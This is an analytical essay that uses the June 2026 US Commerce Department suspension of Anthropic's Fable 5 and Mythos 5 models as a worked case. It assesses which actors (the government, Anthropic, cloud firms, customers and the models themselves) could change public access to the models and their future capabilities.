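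Finally, we need to establish who can act on the answer. Suppose the model's analysis of the published safety reports correctly shows that the tunnel props are too weak. The contractor can replace the props, and the inspector can order the work to stop. The secretary can get the same answer on the same evening, but she still has to persuade one of them to read it.

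## A worked assessment: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and by that night nobody could use them. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both are built on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software. The case is a good test of the method because the actors were strong in different dimensions and each side gave its own account of what happened.

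### The sequence of events

Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way past its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had first mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else.

The two sides describe the next day differently. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to deal with the problem and he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and did not explain the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic left the models online and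 the government then issued a formal order. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept its controls on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) confirmed the global return of Fable 5 on 1 July.

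### The outcome and the actors

The outcome is whether members of the public could use Fable 5 on any given day from 13 to 30 June. People the order covered and people it did not cover need separate assessments, because different things kept each group out. The fixed conditions include the export rules as written and Anthropic's lack of a quick way to check a user's nationality.

| Actor | Cognitive capability | Effective agency | Ownership and control | Institutional authority |
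|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Very high on technical tasks | None over its own availability | None | None |
| Anthropic | High; it built the model and the safeguards | High for switching the model off or improving safeguards, low for telling citizens from foreigners | Holds the weights, rents much of its computing | Sets customers' terms, but cannot permit what the Department forbids |
| Commerce Department | Has its own AI testers, who need access to the models | High for issuing orders, low for changing a model | None over the model | Can require export licences, though lawyers dispute whether this covers access to a model |
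| Cloud distributors (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | High; Amazon's researchers found the weakness | High for selling access, low for restoring a model that Anthropic has withdrawn | Own data centres; Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic | None over the public |
| Customers in the United States | Varies | Can complain, sue or use another model | A contract for access | Citizens can vote, but not within 18 days |
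| Customers outside the United States | Varies | Can use another model or lobby their own governments | A contract for access | None over the Department |

The entries about the weights, the order and the missing nationality check are based on published evidence, but the entries about customers are mostly inference because nobody surveyed what customers could do.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

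The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which News Times (2026) quotes. It did not order a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic needed a licence to supply the models to a French engineer visiting Boston or an American on holiday in Paris, but not to an American in Boston.

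To serve only users like the American in Boston, Anthropic would have had to establish where each user was and whether they were a citizen or lawful resident. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A mistake could have brought criminal or civil penalties, so the company suspended access for everyone.

Institutional authority therefore explains why foreigners lost access, but Americans lost it because Anthropic had no way to check nationality, which was a gap in its effective agency. With such a check, the company could probably have kept Fable 5 running for many Americans. This inference is fairly safe, since Anthropic gave the missing check as its reason for suspending everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such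 controls. If companies build them, a future order of this kind would be less disruptive to Americans, and officials might be more willing to sign it.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations instead of nationalities. A listed company could also give Mythos 5 to its foreign staff, so nobody had to check users' nationality at each login.

### What each actor could have changed

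Public access needed both Anthropic's willingness and the Department's permission, so each had a veto. Under the counterfactual test, both had a large effect. However, the Department could end public access against Anthropic's wishes, while Anthropic could not lawfully restore it if the Department refused.

If the Department had sent no letter, Fable 5 would almost certainly have been online on 13 June, because Anthropic had refused only hours before to withdraw it. A narrower order might also have let most users keep their access. The rule Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, so an order limited to those users might have changed little.

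Lutnick signed the letter, but his signature does not establish who made the decision. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* lists the White House chief of staff among the officials who met to discuss the model. The National Security Agency had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Commerce Department had the formal authority, but others may have had the real authority.

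Anthropic had at least three other choices on 12 June. It could have paused Fable 5 when officials asked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have been issued if it had, but the source had an interest in blaming the company. A pause would still have taken the model offline that day, so the only possible gains were an earlier return and sparing Mythos 5.

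Anthropic could also have disobeyed and kept the service running that night, because the Department could not shut the model off directly. But the government could then have prosecuted the company or sent similar letters to the firms whose computers Anthropic used. Disobeying would probably have extended access by days, at enormous risk to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

Its third choice was to go to court, where it would have had a serious argument. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The Department could reply that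 a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on Fable 5's answers. The essay finds this reply weak, because giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

In Hohfeld's terms, Anthropic may have had an immunity from the order, but an immunity is little use until a court recognises it. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A lawsuit might still have restored access within 18 days, but an assessor should not give that outcome a high probability.

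The cloud distributors had hardly any power over the outcome as sellers. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and said that the cloud platforms would follow, so the public did not need them to regain access. Amazon may have had much more influence as an informant, through Jassy's call to officials. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). At least five other companies had called officials, according to Axios. Without Jassy's call, the order might have come later, in another form, or not at all, and the public record does not show which.

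Amazon's findings carried weight partly because of who delivered them. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the same report and thought the government's response was out of proportion. Within three days, more than 100 cybersecurity experts had asked for a reversal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*), but the order stayed in force for another two weeks. The ability to reach the Treasury secretary by phone evidently counted for more than expertise, though officials may also have given the warning more weight because it ran against Amazon's financial interest.

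No single customer could have changed the result. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the Department withdrew the order a week later, and courts often dismiss a case once the challenged order is gone. Foreign customers had better prospects if they needed a capable model but not Fable 5 in particular. aicentral's *Investor and Informant* recounts that within a day the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with no regional restrictions. Neither Washington nor Zhipu could have withdrawn copies that customers had already downloaded.

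Fable 5 itself could have affected the outcome only by responding differently to Amazon's researchers. Much of that response depended on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that Anthropic had trained to block dangerous exchanges, so crediting the model with that part would count Anthropic's design twice. Once Anthropic withdrew it, the model had no way to argue for its own return. According to a notice about the suspension that Willison (2026) reproduces, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice".

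### What Anthropic's expertise was worth

Despite its expertise, Anthropic at first failed to persuade officials. On 12 June Amodei told senior officials in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. The company argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Its technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the two sides had still not agreed.

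The same expertise had more effect once Anthropic used it to change the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

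Anthropic itself said the technique had never exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos. If so, blocking it cannot have made the public much safer, and the new classifier mattered in the negotiations mainly because it gave officials something to test and approve. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The officials may have used their veto to make Anthropic produce evidence, as Aghion and Tirole's model would allow.

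Expertise would have been far less useful without control of the weights and safeguards. An equally capable outside team could have advised the government but could not have retrained and deployed Anthropic's classifier. But a company with the weights and weaker engineers might have taken months to satisfy the officials.

Nobody can say how many days the repair cut from the suspension, because there were other pressures at the same time. Members of Congress questioned the new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Foreign governments were also taking part in the debate. The Department may have had reasons to lift the order regardless of what Anthropic built.

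### Two readings of the settlement

On one reading, state authority prevailed. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within five hours, and got Fable 5 back only when the Department agreed. The terms also extended to later models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners after a request, though it was under no order and Sam Altman said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

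The other reading is that each side needed the other. The government could stop the model but could not repair its safeguards. Sacks wrote during the dispute that the administration "values Anthropic's technical capabilities". In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, yet when Mythos 5 partially returned in June, government agencies got access along with major firms, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic's promises included early access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing for government research. The company had already been collaborating on such testing for nearly two years, so some of these terms extended existing work.

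The events of 26 June count against a strong version of the second reading. From that day, the organisations the government most wanted to protect could use Mythos 5, while the public still could not use Fable 5. The government could therefore get much of what it needed from Anthropic without lifting the wider ban, but Anthropic had no comparable way to get part of what it needed without the government. Each depended on the other, but Anthropic was less able to withstand a long dispute.

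The best-supported conclusion is that the Department used its authority to decide whether Fable 5 could return, while Anthropic's expertise and control probably affected how soon and on what terms. The sequence of orders supports the claim about the Department. The claim about Anthropic is an inference, and minutes of the negotiations could overturn it, for example by showing that the White House had already set a date.

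### The law since June

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the settlement as a truce that left larger questions open. The Department withdrew the order but did not give up the power it had claimed. Kessler told Congress in July that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He expected the government to write more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to an executive order from early June that asks for a voluntary system, under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, which makes the system less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

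Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that similar restrictions could return. It also reports that President Trump had largely rejected calls for more AI regulation. Anyone assessing the next release should therefore assume that the Department may issue such an order again and that a developer will probably obey it, but should treat the order's legality as unsettled.

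### Who shapes the next model's capabilities

Suppose the stated outcome is instead which tasks Anthropic's next leading model can do on the day of its release, before the company adds any safeguards. The actors and their profiles stay much the same, but the ranking changes:

| Actor | Fable 5's availability in June | The next model's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | First: it could end access and permit its return (evidence) | Third: it can delay a release, but has little say in training (inference) |
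| Anthropic | Second: it carried out the shutdown but could not lawfully reverse it (evidence) | First: it trains the model (evidence) |
| Cloud companies | Third, because of Amazon's report (inference) | Second: they supply computing that training requires (evidence of dependence, inference about influence) |
| Customers in the United States | Fourth: at least one company sued (evidence of the suit, inference about its effect) | Joint fourth: their spending rewards some abilities over others (inference) |
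| Customers outside the United States | Fifth (inference) | Joint fourth, for the same reason (inference) |
| Current Claude models | Last (inference) | Last for now, but possibly rising (inference) |

The Department ranks lower here because its June order concerned who could use a model. The new classifier changed which requests Fable 5 would answer without requiring Anthropic to retrain the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already gave different customers the same underlying abilities with different safeguards. An official who controls the safeguards may have great power over what the public can do with a model but almost no power over the model's underlying abilities.

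Anthropic ranks higher for this outcome because it chooses the training data, the methods and which abilities to aim for, and its co-founders hold a majority of the shareholder vote. But it makes those choices under pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to them unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow its development alone. Competing laboratories should therefore be counted as actors here, though they had little direct part in Fable 5's suspension.

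Suppliers of computing can limit how large a model Anthropic trains, and serving customers uses machines that could otherwise be used for training. In July Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, a decision that Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He also wondered whether serving those subscribers would force Anthropic to cut back on training. If it did, customers would have contributed to a weaker successor without asking for one.

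The current models may gain influence if they do more of the work of building their successors. This influence would amount to real authority only where Anthropic's researchers approved designs they could not check.

The Department could move back up the ranking without sending another letter if Anthropic trained its next model to be worse at hacking because it expected officials to block a more capable one. To check whether this had happened, an assessor would need Anthropic's internal training plans from before and after June, since a company has no reason to announce an ability it decided not to build.
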